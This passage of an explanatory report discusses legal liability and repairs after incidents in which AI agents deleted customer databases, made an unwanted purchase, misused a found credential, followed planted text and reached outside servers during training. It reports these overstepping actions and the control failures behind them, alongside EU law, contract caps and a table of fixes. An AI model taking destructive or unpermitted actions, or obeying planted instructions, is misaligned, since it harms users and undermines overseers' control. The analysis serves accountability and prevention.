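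The statute removes an excuse without creating a new duty to pay. A provider could still use Matthias's reasoning in court to argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no one could have predicted this particular act. The outcome may depend, as it does in the tracing test, on how specifically the court describes the harm. It was predictable that an agent might misuse a credential it found, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this token on a Friday afternoon.

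The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover any of these incidents. Under the directive, manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody was negligent. Software counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses, which would help claimants whose best evidence is in a provider's logs.

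The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data, but not data that people use for professional purposes. According to its recitals, the explanatory text at the beginning, the exclusion applies even if the data are only partly for professional use. Claimants must also be natural persons, which rules out companies. A future loss like SaaStr's or PocketOS's would therefore fall outside the directive. The other incidents would face obstacles too:

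- Grigorev's database was professional, although a student could argue that homework she did for her own education was not.
- An inbox with some work email in it would count as professional. The directive also exempts free open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, which may describe OpenClaw.
- Fowler lost only money, and an unwanted purchase is not one of the kinds of damage covered.

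Businesses that lose data will mostly have to rely on their contracts and on national law. Hu and colleagues refer to a presumption of fault under an EU AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. Baum and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems between providers, who must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers, who must assign competent people to oversee them. However, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

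The contracts usually favour the provider. OpenAI's terms of use at the time of Fowler's egg purchase supplied its services "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. That cap would have covered the $31.43 purchase, but it would cover little of the loss to a company that had lost its customers' bookings. In the EU, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability under the new directive, but that won't help a business whose data the directive doesn't cover.

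Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI covering the break-in, and the people waiting for rental cars had presumably made no agreement with Railway or Cursor. These outsiders may therefore be freer to sue than the customers, but they would still need a legal ground and proof of their loss.

### Repair

The duty to prevent a repeat falls under active responsibility, so it doesn't have to wait for a decision about blame or payment. The findings on control indicate what needs to change.

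| Finding | Change that follows | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction never reached the agent | Keep standing limits outside the conversation | Provider |
| The instruction arrived and did not govern | Remove the permission instead of rewording the rule | Deployer for its own accounts, provider for the product |
| The agent misread the facts | Show what a command will affect, and delay deletions | Provider and hosting platform |
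| The agent followed someone else's reasons | Change the default or the scoring rule, or block the planted text | Provider or model developer |
| Nobody had both the knowledge and the accountability | Name one person to decide and give that person the facts | Head of the organisation |

Rewording a rule is the easiest repair but often the wrong one, because Leung and colleagues would not call a written prohibition alone an enforceable boundary. Read-only access would protect Yue's mail better than the rule her agent wrote into its memory file.

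The party most to blame may not be the one that can do the most to repair the problem. Grigorev was careless, but his new precautions protect only one platform. Anthropic could protect other equally careless users by making Claude Code list everything a command would destroy, with no way to skip that step. Providers can't make such changes overnight, though, and customers can't force them to, so a deployer who has just learned of the danger should make a separate backup the same day.

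Most of the repairs after these incidents were what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call safety engineering. Railway's 48-hour delay makes the arrangement as a whole respond better to what the customer wants, even though it doesn't make any agent less likely to request a deletion. Similarly, OpenAI's stored web pages keep an agent in training away from other people's servers, however it responds to a refusal.

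Technical repairs can leave a tracing problem in place. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, but it hasn't publicly said who decides what an unreleased model may reach. If nobody has that job, another risky combination of model and access could go ahead without anyone considering the two together. Somebody also has to test the repair, preferably by recreating the incident with the change in place, much as Grigorev's nightly job now tests his backups.
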